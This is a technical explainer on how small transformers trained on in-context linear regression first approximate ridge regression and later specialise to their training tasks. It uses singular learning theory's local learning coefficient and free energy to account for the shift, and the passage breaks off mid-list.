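# Singular learning theory and the transient ridge solution in in-context regression transformers

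## In-context linear regression and its two best predictors

Transient ridge is a pattern in the training of small transformers on linear regression problems. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, takes in a sequence and outputs a prediction at each position. When researchers train one on regression problems from a fixed set, its predictions often come close to those of ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works on any problem of the same kind. Later in training, the model moves away from ridge regression and specializes to the problems in its training set. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) named the pattern in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They explain it with singular learning theory (SLT), a theory of Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings give the same function.

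The setting comes from research on in-context learning, the ability of a trained model to learn to solve a problem from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. This ability is hard to study exactly in language models because nobody can list the tasks in a web-scale corpus or write down the ideal response to each. With linear regression, researchers can do both. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) built the version that later work relies on in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*.

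### What the transformer has to do

A task is a vector *w* of *d* numbers. It defines one regression problem, in which each input *x* (also a vector of *d* numbers) has the target

$$y = w^\top x + \varepsilon,$$

where ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ². The transformer never receives *w*. It receives the sequence x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, up to K pairs, and at each x it must predict the y that follows. One sequence therefore poses K problems of decreasing difficulty. At the first position the model has no examples to go on, and at the last it has K − 1. The training loss is the squared error averaged over all K positions. Since the weights do not change while the model processes a sequence, any estimate of *w* has to come out of the computation on that sequence.

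Before training, Raventós and colleagues draw M task vectors from a standard Gaussian distribution and keep them fixed for the whole run. M is the task diversity. To make each training sequence, they pick one of the M tasks uniformly at random and draw new inputs and noise. They usually use dimension d = 8, sequence length K = 16 and noise variance σ² = 0.25. Carroll and colleagues keep the dimension and sequence length but halve the noise variance to 0.125.

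Only the tasks repeat in this scheme. A run of 500,000 steps with 256 sequences per step uses 128 million distinct training sequences, but with M = 32,768, each task appears about 3,900 times. "Memorizing" therefore has a narrower meaning here than in most of machine learning. The model stores the M task vectors in its weights in some form, rather than individual training examples.

Two tests show what a model has learned. The first uses new sequences built from the M training tasks. The second draws a new Gaussian task for every sequence, and the model's error on these sequences is the out-of-distribution loss. A model that has only memorized its M tasks does badly on the second test unless M is very large.

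### One formula with two priors

Under squared error, the best possible prediction of y is its average value given everything in the context. Because y is linear in *w*, that average equals ŵᵀx, where ŵ is the average of *w* given the examples so far. Bayes' rule supplies this average, the posterior mean. At position k it is

$$\hat w_k = \frac{\int w\, p(w) \prod_{j<k} p(y_j \mid x_j, w)\, dw}{\int p(w) \prod_{j<k} p(y_j \mid x_j, w)\, dw}.$$

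The prior p(w) describes which tasks are likely before any examples arrive. The product is the likelihood, which measures how well a candidate task fits the examples.

Suppose the prior puts probability 1/M on each of the training tasks w₁ to w_M. The integral becomes a sum, and the result is the discrete minimum mean squared error (dMMSE) predictor:

$$\hat w_k^{\text{dMMSE}} = \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j<k}(y_j - w_m^\top x_j)^2\right) w_m}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j<k}(y_j - w_m^\top x_j)^2\right)}.$$

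This is a weighted average of the training tasks. A task's weight decreases exponentially with its squared error on the context. With no examples, all the weights are equal and the estimate is the plain average of the M tasks.

Now suppose instead that the prior is the Gaussian from which the tasks originally came. A Gaussian prior and a Gaussian likelihood give a Gaussian posterior, whose mean is the ridge predictor:

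$$\hat w_k^{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I_d)^{-1} X^\top Y.$$

Here the rows of X are the inputs seen so far, Y contains their targets, and I_d is the identity matrix. Without the σ² term, the formula would be ordinary least squares. This term pulls the estimate towards zero, more strongly when examples are fewer or noisier. The formula does not depend on the M training tasks.

Turnbull and Simon (2026) emphasize in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that the two predictors share a likelihood and differ only in the prior. They also prove that replacing the M tasks in the dMMSE predictor with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance gives ridge regression, with the sample mean and covariance in place of the true ones. The differences between dMMSE and ridge therefore come from sampling error in the mean and covariance, and from the finer structure of the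 finite set of tasks that a Gaussian does not capture.

### A one-dimensional example

Take d = 1 and two training tasks, w = +1 and w = −1, with σ² = 0.125. The context holds one example, x = 1 and y = 0.5.

Ridge gives xy/(x² + σ²) = 0.5/1.125, or about 0.44. It accepts the slope that the example suggests, 0.5, and shrinks it a little.

For dMMSE, the task +1 misses the target by 0.5 and gets weight exp(−0.25/0.25) = e⁻¹. The task −1 misses by 1.5 and gets weight exp(−2.25/0.25) = e⁻⁹. The first weight is nearly 3,000 times the second, so the estimate is

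$$\frac{e^{-1} - e^{-9}}{e^{-1} + e^{-9}} \approx 0.999.$$

Each answer is right under its own assumption about which slopes can occur. If only +1 and −1 can occur, y = 0.5 almost certainly came from +1, because that requires noise of about 1.4 standard deviations, while −1 requires more than four. If any slope can occur, the natural estimate is near 0.5. In the noiseless case, which *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats, dMMSE puts all its weight on the training task that fits the context best.

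More examples help dMMSE only if the task comes from the training set. If the true slope is 0.5 and the context holds ten examples with x = 1 and y = 0.5, the ridge estimate rises to 0.494. The dMMSE estimate moves even closer to 1, and more data of this kind will not correct it. With a true slope of +1 and noise-free examples, dMMSE is essentially exact after one example, while ridge gives 0.889 after one and 0.988 after ten.

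### Where the two predictors differ, and by how much

The slope of +1 is the case that matters for training. Here the gap between the two estimates closes as examples accumulate, because both converge on the true task when it belongs to the training set. The gap is wide early on because a few examples leave the task uncertain, so the estimates depend heavily on the prior.

The contrast is sharper in eight dimensions. Without noise, each example would fix *w* along one direction, and ridge would estimate zero along the rest. Its average squared error starts at 8 and falls by about 1 per example, so it is still near 5 after three examples. With M = 16, three examples are usually enough for dMMSE to identify the right task and predict almost perfectly. Carroll and colleagues found that most of the variation in loss between models trained with different values of M occurs in the first five positions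 of the sequence.

The difference in predictions converts directly into a difference in loss. For squared error, any predictor's expected loss exceeds that of the best predictor by exactly the mean squared distance between their predictions. On the training distribution dMMSE is the best predictor, so

$$L(\text{ridge}) - L(\text{dMMSE}) = \mathbb{E}\left[(\hat y^{\text{ridge}} - \hat y^{\text{dMMSE}})^2\right].$$

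The right-hand side is positive for every finite M, so ridge always has the higher training loss. The size of the gap depends on M and is easy to calculate at the first position, where ridge estimates the task as zero and dMMSE estimates it as the average of the M training tasks. The gap there is the squared length of that average, which is d/M for a typical draw. In eight dimensions, this is 1 for M = 8 and less than 0.01 for M = 1,024.

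At later positions, dMMSE also approaches ridge as M grows, but more slowly. The dMMSE sum is in effect a random-sample approximation to the ridge integral, so it converges to the integral for any fixed context. However, each further example narrows the range of plausible tasks, so it takes a larger M before several training tasks fall inside that range. Carroll and colleagues evaluated both formulas on the training distributions and confirmed that the gap in loss shrinks as M increases. On tasks from outside the training set, the gap persists to much larger M. Raventós and colleagues found that dMMSE still does significantly worse than ridge on these tasks at M of roughly 32,000.

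### The puzzle

Training lowers the loss, and dMMSE has the lowest possible loss. So why does a model learn ridge at all? And why does it later lose ridge, which is already a good solution?

Turnbull and Simon call generalization in this setting "rather paradoxical". A model that fully optimized its objective would treat every context as coming from one of the M training tasks, so any success on new tasks has to come from falling short of the optimum. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, ask why a model that underfits should end up with ridge, the predictor that matches the true source of the tasks, rather than underfit in some other way. Raventós and colleagues found that their transformers at moderate M outperformed a blurred version of dMMSE, another predictor that limited capacity might produce. The blurred version replaces each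 stored task with a small Gaussian cloud, and they chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks.

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) first named this kind of transience, in a classification setting. The model saw eight labeled images of handwritten characters and had to label a ninth. Three of the eight came from the same class as the ninth, and every class kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either copy the label from the context or recall it from its weights. To tell these apart, the researchers tested the model on sequences with randomly reassigned labels, where recall was useless. Accuracy on this test rose well above chance and then sank back while the training loss kept falling. Earlier experiments with the same settings had stopped at 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, whereas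 most of the new runs lasted 50 million.

Adding classes slowed the decline, and making the network deeper had no consistent effect. A penalty on large weights appeared to stop the decline over the training times tested. Singh and colleagues took this as a sign that copying from context needs smaller weights than recall does. They were not certain why recall should win in the end, since either strategy can solve their training task. Regression is a better test case for this question because the advantage of dMMSE is known exactly.

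That advantage explains why ridge eventually fades but makes it harder to understand why ridge appears. A bias towards simple solutions, which other researchers had proposed, could explain why ridge appears but not why it fades. Carroll and colleagues combine the two explanations in a tradeoff between loss and complexity that shifts as training proceeds.

### Two levels of Bayesian inference

Bayes' rule enters this subject twice, and readers easily mix up the two uses.

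Within one context, the transformer's weights are fixed and the unknown is the task. The data are the few examples in the sequence, and the prior is a distribution over task vectors. Ridge and dMMSE both solve this inference problem exactly, but under different priors.

Over the course of training, the unknown is the weights, the data are the *n* training sequences, and the prior is a distribution over weights. The posterior gives a probability to each region of parameter space, such as a region where the network computes something close to ridge or one where it computes something close to dMMSE. SLT describes this kind of inference, but transformers are trained by gradient descent, so SLT's relevance to real training is a hypothesis that needs evidence.

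A learner can follow Bayes' rule over weights and still, for a while, favour a network that uses the "wrong" prior over tasks. The term "non-Bayesian" has been applied at both levels, which is confusing. Raventós and colleagues speak of "non-Bayesian in-context learning" when a transformer trained on many tasks behaves like ridge, because it is not using its M training tasks as the prior. Carroll and colleagues consider the posterior over the weights of the same models. With enough data, this posterior should always favour dMMSE if the network can represent it well enough, so they describe a model that stays at ridge as a possible case of "non-Bayesian pre-training".

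Wurgaft and colleagues use both levels at once, but their training-time posterior is over just two predictors, one memorizing and one generalizing, rather than over individual weight settings. Each predictor separately infers the task from the context. In their view, whether in-context learning counts as Bayesian depends on the assumptions we attribute to the learner, including any prior preference for simple predictors.

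## What transformers do during training

### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues trained transformers at values of M up to about a million and compared their predictions with those of dMMSE and ridge. Their main model, which had eight layers, performed like dMMSE up to M of about 64. As M increased further, the model's error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge much faster than dMMSE's error does, but its training loss was above the minimum.

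A model can miss the minimum because it has seen too little data. To test this, Raventós and colleagues held M fixed and doubled, then quadrupled, the number of sequences per training step. For M from 1,024 to 16,384, the extra data moved the predictions away from ridge, as expected. For M of 32,768 and above, it moved them closer to ridge, even though dMMSE still had the lower training loss. They therefore placed the task-diversity threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, and found the same range when they doubled the number of training steps instead.

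The threshold depends on the setup. A smaller, four-layer model had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096. Raising the problem dimension from 8 to 16 and then to 32 roughly doubled the threshold each time. A stronger penalty on large weights lowered the threshold, though performance also got worse.

The same experiments gave early evidence of transient ridge. In the smaller model, when M was below the threshold, the distance from ridge shrank early in training and then grew again. For M up to 1,024, the number of steps the model took to come closest to ridge grew roughly as M to the power 0.47, so quadrupling M almost doubled the number of steps. Above the threshold, the distance kept shrinking, even when training lasted four times as long.

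### Out-of-distribution loss falls, then rises

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, described the reversal directly and called it "forgetting". They used the same kind of eight-layer model and followed its loss on fresh Gaussian tasks through 500,000 steps. The result depended on M:

- From 2 to 8, the out-of-distribution loss never improved on its starting value, and the model ended at dMMSE.
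- From 16 to 64, it fell part of the way and rose again, and the model ended at dMMSE. The appendix counts this as forgetting, though the main text does not.
- From 128 to 2,048, it fell all the way to the loss of ridge, then rose. Training ended with the model somewhere between the two predictors.
- From 4,096 upwards, it fell to the loss of ridge and stayed there.

Ridge is the best predictor on Gaussian tasks, so a model cannot match its loss there while giving substantially different answers. The match at the lowest point is therefore strong evidence that the model predicts much as ridge does. For M = 256, Panwar and colleagues also found that the match held at every context length.

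Their last group begins at M = 4,096, well below the threshold of at least 16,384 that Raventós and colleagues found with the same architecture and the same amount of training. The two numbers measure different things, because a model with M = 4,096 can finish training with a loss that looks the same as ridge's even though more data would still slowly move its predictions towards dMMSE. Where a model ends up therefore depends on how long it is trained.

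Panwar and colleagues still observed forgetting when they changed the model's size, learning rate and learning-rate schedule. Forgetting was more pronounced in higher dimensions when they compared d = 3, 8 and 16 at a constant signal-to-noise ratio. For M between 256 and 2,048, larger models forgot more, which is evidence against the idea that models forget because they are too small for the problem.

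### Twenty-four runs from one starting point

Carroll and colleagues trained 24 transformers to compare models with different values of M throughout training. Of these, 23 had M between 1 and 32,768, and one received a new Gaussian task for every sequence. Each had two layers, four attention heads per layer and 2.65 million parameters, so they were shallower and wider than the earlier models. Training lasted 150,000 steps of 1,024 sequences, about 154 million sequences in all, with no penalty on large weights.

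All 24 models started from the same random weights, so differences between them come from the training data. The task sets were nested. For example, the set for M = 16 contained every task in the set for M = 8, plus eight more. One task, the "root task", was therefore in every set, so the researchers could test all the models on the same sequences without leaving any model's training distribution.

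The trained models with M up to 128 ended close to dMMSE, and those with M of 362 or more ended close to ridge. The models with M = 182 and M = 256 finished in between. Their loss was still falling very slowly when training stopped, so their final position may not be stable.

The ridge solution was transient as M approached the threshold. For M from 16 to 128, the out-of-distribution loss fell towards that of ridge and then rose to that of dMMSE. The loss dipped only partially at M = 6 and 8, and rose only partially at M = 182 and 256. Three smaller versions of the architecture behaved similarly, with slightly lower thresholds.

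The critical time is the training step at which the out-of-distribution loss is lowest. Carroll and colleagues identified it from lightly smoothed loss curves computed on 512 test sequences.

| M | Critical time (steps) | Where training ended |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,360 | dMMSE |
| 16 | 2,570 | dMMSE |
| 32 | 3,180 | dMMSE |
| 46 | 3,300 | dMMSE |
| 64 | 9,200 | dMMSE |
| 90 | 12,540 | dMMSE |
| 128 | 14,700 | dMMSE |
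| 182 | 24,900 | in between |
| 256 | 29,700 | in between |
| 362 | 28,300 | ridge |
| 724 | 39,900 | ridge |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | ridge |
| unlimited | 150,000 | ridge |

Models trained on more tasks turn later, but the increase is uneven. The critical time rises by less than a third between M = 16 and M = 46, then nearly triples between M = 46 and M = 64. Each value comes from a single run, so the table cannot show how much of this unevenness would recur with another random starting point.

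The step count is also an imperfect measure of how far the weights could have moved, because the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, rose linearly over the first 50,000 steps. Every transient model reached its critical time during this period. The model with M = 16 reached it at step 2,570, and the model with M = 128 reached it at step 14,700, when the learning rate was almost six times as high. The gap in steps therefore understates how much more the weights of the M = 128 model could have moved.

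The critical time, when out-of-distribution loss is lowest, marks the start of a move away from ridge only in models that later approach dMMSE. Models above the threshold also have a critical time, but they stay close to ridge afterward. For example, the model with M = 362 reached its lowest out-of-distribution loss at step 28,300 and still ended close to ridge.

### Tracing the paths with principal components

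A loss curve reduces a model's behaviour to one number per training step. To see more of that behaviour, Carroll and colleagues used joint trajectory principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which the predictions of all the models vary over training.

1. Fix 512 sequences built from the root task. A model makes 16 predictions on each, so its behaviour at one moment is a list of 8,192 numbers.
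2. Record this list at 2,203 points during the training of each of the 24 models. Stacked together, the lists form a table with about 53,000 rows.
3. Subtract the average row, then find the direction in the 8,192-dimensional space along which the rows vary most. This is the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it.
4. Project every row onto these two directions. Each model's training becomes a curve in a plane.
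5. Compute what dMMSE (for each M) and ridge would predict on the same sequences, and project those predictions onto the plane as fixed points.

The analysis uses the two formulas only in its last step. They do not affect which directions it finds, so any alignment between those directions and the formulas is informative.

The first component largely follows the loss on the root task, so it measures progress through training. The second lines up with the difference between ridge and dMMSE. For low M, the curves run directly to the dMMSE point. As M grows, they bend further towards ridge before turning back, and beyond the threshold they go to ridge and stay there. The turning points along the second component coincide with the lowest out-of-distribution loss. Because the analysis uses only sequences from a training task, it adds to the loss curves by showing that the detour through ridge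 also changes how a model treats a task it is memorizing.

Together the two components account for 27.5% of the variance, so most of the variation lies outside the plane, and two points that look close in the plot may be far apart in their full lists of predictions. Carroll and colleagues therefore also measured the distances between the transformers' predictions and those of the two formulas without any projection, and used these distances to judge which models approximate which formula. The shape of the curves also depends on which checkpoints are included. It changed noticeably when the researchers used only evenly spaced checkpoints, which give less weight to the early steps.

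A more basic problem is that this method can produce turning points from noise. Take a point that drifts at random through a space with very many dimensions. Its principal components over a period of length T are approximately cosine waves. The first is half a wave, cos(πt/T), and the second is a full wave, cos(2πt/T). Since

$$\cos(2\pi t/T) = 2\cos^2(\pi t/T) - 1,$$

plotting one against the other gives a parabola. The path appears to head somewhere, turn around and come back, though nothing has attracted or repelled it. Curves of this family are called Lissajous curves.

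Carroll and colleagues accept this and treat the turn as meaningful only because the out-of-distribution loss, measured on separate data without any principal components, turns at the same time. They are right to establish the transience from the loss curves first and then use the trajectory plot to show how it varies with M. Random drift would also not obviously explain why the bend deepens as M rises and why the return disappears above the threshold.

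Of the 16 predictions, those at positions 3, 4 and 5 contribute most to the second component. At these positions, the context is long enough for dMMSE to narrow down the training tasks but too short for ridge to estimate the task well. A study that scored only the final prediction would miss most of the signal, which is why Carroll and colleagues stress that they train and evaluate on every position.

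### Do the models really implement ridge?

So far, "ridge" has meant that a transformer's predictions match the ridge regression formula on test sequences. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) argue in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* that researchers have wrongly inferred from this kind of match that transformers carry out a standard regression algorithm.

The researchers trained transformers on noise-free regression problems with d = 20 and 40 examples per sequence. They drew a new task for every sequence but took all the inputs from one randomly chosen 10-dimensional subspace. They then tested the model on inputs from the remaining 10 dimensions. Least squares works equally well in both subspaces because its formula contains no preferred direction, but the transformer did much worse outside the subspace it had trained on. When the researchers mixed inputs from the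 two subspaces, the error rose gradually with the share of unfamiliar directions. The model's errors also did not match those of least squares applied only to the familiar part of each input.

The result is convincing evidence against the claim that these models run a general least-squares routine, but it bears less directly on transient ridge. This is because nothing in the training data could have taught the model how to handle the missing 10 directions, whereas Carroll and colleagues draw inputs from all eight dimensions in both training and testing. Their out-of-distribution test changes only the tasks.

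Hill and colleagues report very similar failures when they restrict the tasks, rather than the inputs, to a subspace. These failures support the conclusion even less. The best predictor for tasks from a 10-dimensional subspace is Bayesian with a prior that covers only that subspace, so it would also fail on tasks outside it. The dMMSE predictor fails on new tasks for the same reason.

They also found that on familiar data, once the number of examples exceeded the number of dimensions, the transformer's error was several orders of magnitude above that of least squares. This rules out an exact implementation of least squares. But without noise, least squares recovers the task at that point up to rounding error, so almost any approximation has a much larger error, as the ridge baseline of Hill and colleagues also did. In the transient ridge experiments, the noise variance is 0.125, so no predictor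 can have an expected loss below 0.125, and errors this small would barely affect the loss.

Other evidence is mixed. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) tested a 12-layer transformer on least-squares problems whose targets came from an unfamiliar distribution. The model was far more brittle than gradient descent, a standard step-by-step method for solving such problems. By contrast, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) gave a small trained model the same 50 in-context examples for all 100 query points and found that its outputs lay close to the least-squares line. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) treats Hill and colleagues' result as a counterexample to inferring a general procedure from strong performance, and regards the mechanism as unsettled.

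The evidence for transient ridge supports only the claim that models at intermediate M, at their critical times, predict much as ridge does on Gaussian inputs and tasks of ordinary size. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether their transformers approximate the ideal predictors on all inputs. Saying that a model "is at ridge" describes what it computes over that range of inputs and doesn't establish how it does so.

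### What predictions leave open

Averages over tasks can hide differences between them. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) measured memorization separately for each task in transformers trained on sequences from Markov chains (random processes in which the next symbol depends on the current one). With more than about 256 chains in the training set, the models memorized only some of them. Extrapolation suggested that with more than about 5,000 chains, they would memorize none.

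A regression model that finishes training between the two predictors, such as one with M = 256, might have memorized half its tasks well and treat the others as ridge would, or it might blend the two predictors on every task. The average loss could be the same in both cases. The trajectory analysis cannot distinguish them because it uses only the root task, which a given model may memorize earlier or later than other tasks.

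Comparing predictions also reveals little about whether two models have found the same solution internally. Raventós and colleagues looked for evidence in the weights by measuring the training loss along a straight line between the weights of two trained models. They found a high loss barrier between models with M below 8,192 and a model trained on unlimited tasks. Models with large M lay in the same low-loss region as the unlimited-task model, which supports the idea that they share a solution. But these comparisons used models at the end of training, and a model passing through ridge at step 10,000 might be in a different region.

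Transformers might learn the ridge solution first because it is simpler in some exact sense, or because gradient descent happens to build it faster. Either would produce the same dip in the out-of-distribution loss, so to tell them apart, researchers need a measure of complexity that they can obtain independently of the loss curve. Carroll and colleagues use the local learning coefficient from SLT, which they estimate from how the loss changes when they perturb a trained model's weights.

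## How a Bayesian learner trades loss against complexity

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures how precisely a network's weights must match a solution for the loss to stay low. Some solutions tolerate large changes to many weights, so they occupy a large region of parameter space. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over the whole space, and a large region can hold more of it than a small region with slightly lower loss. SLT describes how this balance between loss and region size shifts as the number of training sequences, n, increases.

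### Measuring room by volume

Let θ stand for a setting of all the network's weights, and let θ* be a local minimum of the loss. For a small tolerance ε, V(ε) is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is less than ε above the loss at θ*. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define λ by how fast this volume shrinks as ε goes to zero:

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \varepsilon)^{m-1}.$$

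Here c is a positive constant and m, the multiplicity, is a positive whole number. In many simple cases m is 1, so the logarithm disappears. Halving the tolerance then divides the volume by 2 to the power λ. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, therefore describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify a parameter with half the error.

With a single weight, λ is the exponent of ε in the length of the interval where the loss stays below ε. The loss θ² stays below ε when θ lies between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. For the loss θ⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. When ε drops from 0.01 to 0.0001, the interval for θ² shrinks by a factor of ten and the interval for θ⁴ by a factor of only about three. Both losses have their only minimum at θ = 0, so the location of the minimum does not determine λ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular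 Learning Theory* (2026) makes the same point with another pair of losses.

With two weights and the loss θ₁² + θ₂², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is θ₁² alone, the second weight can take any value in the neighbourhood, and the low-loss settings form a strip whose area is proportional to √ε. This gives λ = 1/2, the same as without the second weight, because a flat direction does not add to λ.

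*Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024) lists rules that cover many other cases. If the loss is a sum of terms that involve separate weights, their values of λ add. If it is a product of such terms, λ is the smallest of their values. In the loss θ₁²θ₂⁴, an example from Lau and colleagues, the factors have values 1/2 and 1/4 at the origin, so λ = 1/4. In θ₁²θ₂², both factors have the value 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Ties like this produce the logarithmic factor in the volume.

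Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models, in which one parameter setting is best and the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. With P parameters, the loss near that point behaves like a sum of P squares, so λ = P/2. Neural networks are singular, meaning they break these conditions, and their λ can be far smaller than P/2.

### Why counting parameters or measuring curvature is not enough

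If complexity is measured as half the parameter count, it is the same for every solution of a given network. For the main transformer that Carroll and colleagues trained, it is about 1.3 million whether the weights implement ridge or dMMSE, so it cannot explain why a learner would start with one solution and move to the other.

A linear network with four weights shows what the count misses. It combines two inputs into one hidden value, using weights b₁ and b₂, and turns that value into two outputs, using weights a₁ and a₂. Assume that the inputs are independent with variance 1. If the correct output is always zero, the loss is

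$$(a_1^2 + a_2^2)(b_1^2 + b_2^2).$$

Each factor has λ = 1, so by the product rule the zero solution has λ = 1 at the origin. Now suppose the correct output is a nonzero function the network can represent. Doubling both a weights and halving both b weights leaves the outputs unchanged, so the perfect settings form a curve. The loss is flat in one direction and curves upwards in the other three, which gives λ = 3/2. Half the parameter count is 2 in both cases. The LLC therefore depends on the function the network has to compute, and more generally on the data distribution.

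Another approach is to use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, to count the directions in which the loss curves. This works for the nonzero function above, where the count is three. But it can't distinguish θ⁴ from θ⁶, because both have a second derivative of zero at their minimum, even though λ is 1/4 for θ⁴ and 1/6 for θ⁶.

The size of the curvature is also unreliable because it depends on how the network represents a function. For example, a network might multiply its input by a and then by b, with loss (ab − 1)². It computes the same function at a = b = 1 and at a = 2, b = 1/2, but the largest curvature is 4 at the first setting and 8.5 at the second. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables that preserves the loss. They stress that this holds only in the limit of small ε. At a fixed ε, the volume does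 change, so the result does not automatically apply to estimates of the LLC, which have to perturb the weights by a finite amount.

### The free energy of a region

Suppose that a Bayesian learner has seen n training sequences. Let φ(θ) be the prior over weights and Lₙ(θ) the average negative log likelihood of the sequences, which plays the part of the training loss. The posterior probability of a region U is proportional to

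$$Z_n(U) = \int_U e^{-n L_n(\theta)}\,\varphi(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

This integral is the evidence for the region, and the free energy is minus its logarithm, Fₙ(U) = −log Zₙ(U). The region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability.

A rough volume estimate gives the λ log n term. Taking the factor exp(−nLₙ(θ*)) out of the integral leaves exp(−n × excess loss), which is close to 1 where the excess loss is well below 1/n and close to 0 where it is well above. The remaining integral is therefore roughly V(1/n), the volume of settings whose loss is within 1/n of the minimum. When m = 1, this volume is proportional to n^(−λ), so its negative logarithm is λ log n plus a constant. For example, if the excess loss is θ², the integral is exactly √(π/n), and its negative logarithm is ½ log n plus a constant, as λ = 1/2 predicts.

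Watanabe's free energy formula makes this precise for singular models and for the random training loss Lₙ:

$$F_n(U) = n L_n(\theta^*) + \lambda(\theta^*) \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O(1).$$

The last term contains everything that stays bounded as n increases, including the effect of the prior. In a regular model, the complexity term is (P/2) log n, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians use to choose between models.

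The logarithm can also be understood in terms of prediction. Watanabe shows that a Bayesian learner with n examples predicts the next one with an expected loss about λ/n above the minimum. The free energy is the running total of these prediction losses. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n grows like log n, the excesses add up to about λ log n. The complexity term is therefore the total extra loss the learner incurs while learning where in the region the good weights are.

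The formula has conditions:

- The data are independent draws from one distribution, as *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes of the theory as a whole.
- The parameter space is closed and bounded, and the prior is positive at θ*.
- The loss is an analytic function of the weights, which means that a power series describes it near every point.
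- No setting in the region has a lower loss than θ*, and none with an equal loss has a smaller λ.
- The region has "relatively finite variance". Its best settings all make the same predictions. For any other setting, some fixed multiple of the average log-likelihood advantage of the best settings bounds the average square of that advantage.

In-context regression meets the independence condition if each whole sequence counts as one example, because the task set is fixed and sequences are drawn independently. The variance condition is less certain. It is guaranteed when the model can represent the true distribution exactly, but using squared error amounts to modelling y as Gaussian with a fixed variance around the prediction. The true distribution of y given a context is a mixture of M Gaussians, one per task. Lau and colleagues point out that the technical conditions are sufficient but not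 necessary, so the formula could still hold if one were violated, though this would not be guaranteed.

### When the posterior moves from ridge to dMMSE

Let U be a region around a ridge solution and V a region around a dMMSE solution. The log-odds between them are the difference in their free energies. Write Δℓ for the extra loss of ridge and Δλ for the extra LLC of dMMSE. If the lower-order terms cancel,

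$$\log\frac{p_n(U)}{p_n(V)} = F_n(V) - F_n(U) = \Delta\lambda\,\log n - \Delta\ell\, n.$$

When this is positive, ridge has more posterior probability. The simplicity of ridge counts in proportion to log n, while its extra loss counts in proportion to n, so dMMSE must win in the end if Δℓ is positive. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the switching condition

$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta\ell}.$$

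The left-hand side increases for n above 3, so a given ratio on the right gives a single switching point in that range. If Δλ is zero or negative, there is no switch and dMMSE has the advantage throughout.

If Δλ = 20 and Δℓ = 0.01, values chosen only for illustration, their ratio is 2,000 and the condition holds at n ≈ 19,800. The odds shift abruptly, from about 100,000 to 1 in favour of ridge at n = 18,500 to about 57,000 to 1 in favour of dMMSE at n = 21,000.

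| Δλ | Δℓ | Δλ/Δℓ | Switch at n ≈ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | 2,000 | 19,800 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 4,000 | 42,600 |
| 40 | 0.005 | 8,000 | 91,400 |

Halving the loss gap slightly more than doubles the switching point, because log n also increases. Doubling Δλ has the same effect. Doubling both the loss gap and Δλ leaves the switching point unchanged.

In the first example, the odds in favour of ridge rise until n = Δλ/Δℓ = 2,000 and then fall. Beyond that point, a learner confined to the dMMSE region would predict new training sequences better than one confined to the ridge region. But the free energy adds up all past prediction losses, and dMMSE's larger early losses keep its free energy above ridge's until n = 19,800. Watanabe notes more generally that the posterior need not select the region with the lowest prediction error.

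This movement of the posterior between regions of a single model is called internal model selection. Watanabe contrasts it with learning in regular models, where the posterior narrows gradually around one point. Wang and Murfet use a special case in which two solutions have equal loss. The term in n then cancels, and the posterior favors the solution with the lower LLC regardless of the amount of data.

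The formula applies to large n, but a switch happens at a finite n. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) tests whether this matters in a network small enough to sample from its posterior. The network compresses six features into two dimensions and reconstructs them, and its solutions arrange weight vectors as the corners of a regular polygon. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and λ = 7, while the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and λ = 8.5. Chen and colleagues derived these values exactly. With a constant added for the effect of the prior, the formula predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at n = 601. In samples from the posterior, the switch occurred between n = 600 and n = 700.

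That is a close match for an asymptotic formula. But below n = 400, many samples lay far from any known solution, and Chen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison in that range. Their network is also much smaller than a transformer.

### Low, intermediate and high task diversity

As M increases, the loss gap between ridge and dMMSE shrinks. Carroll and colleagues also expect the LLC of dMMSE to rise, which makes sense if each additional task takes more precision to store. Both changes delay the switch. They derive a prediction for each of three ranges of M:

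- **Low M.** dMMSE has a much lower loss than ridge and also a lower LLC. Ridge never has the advantage, so training should go directly to dMMSE, with no detour through ridge.
- **Intermediate M.** dMMSE has a lower loss but a higher LLC. Training should approach ridge first and then turn towards dMMSE, after a number of steps that increases with M.
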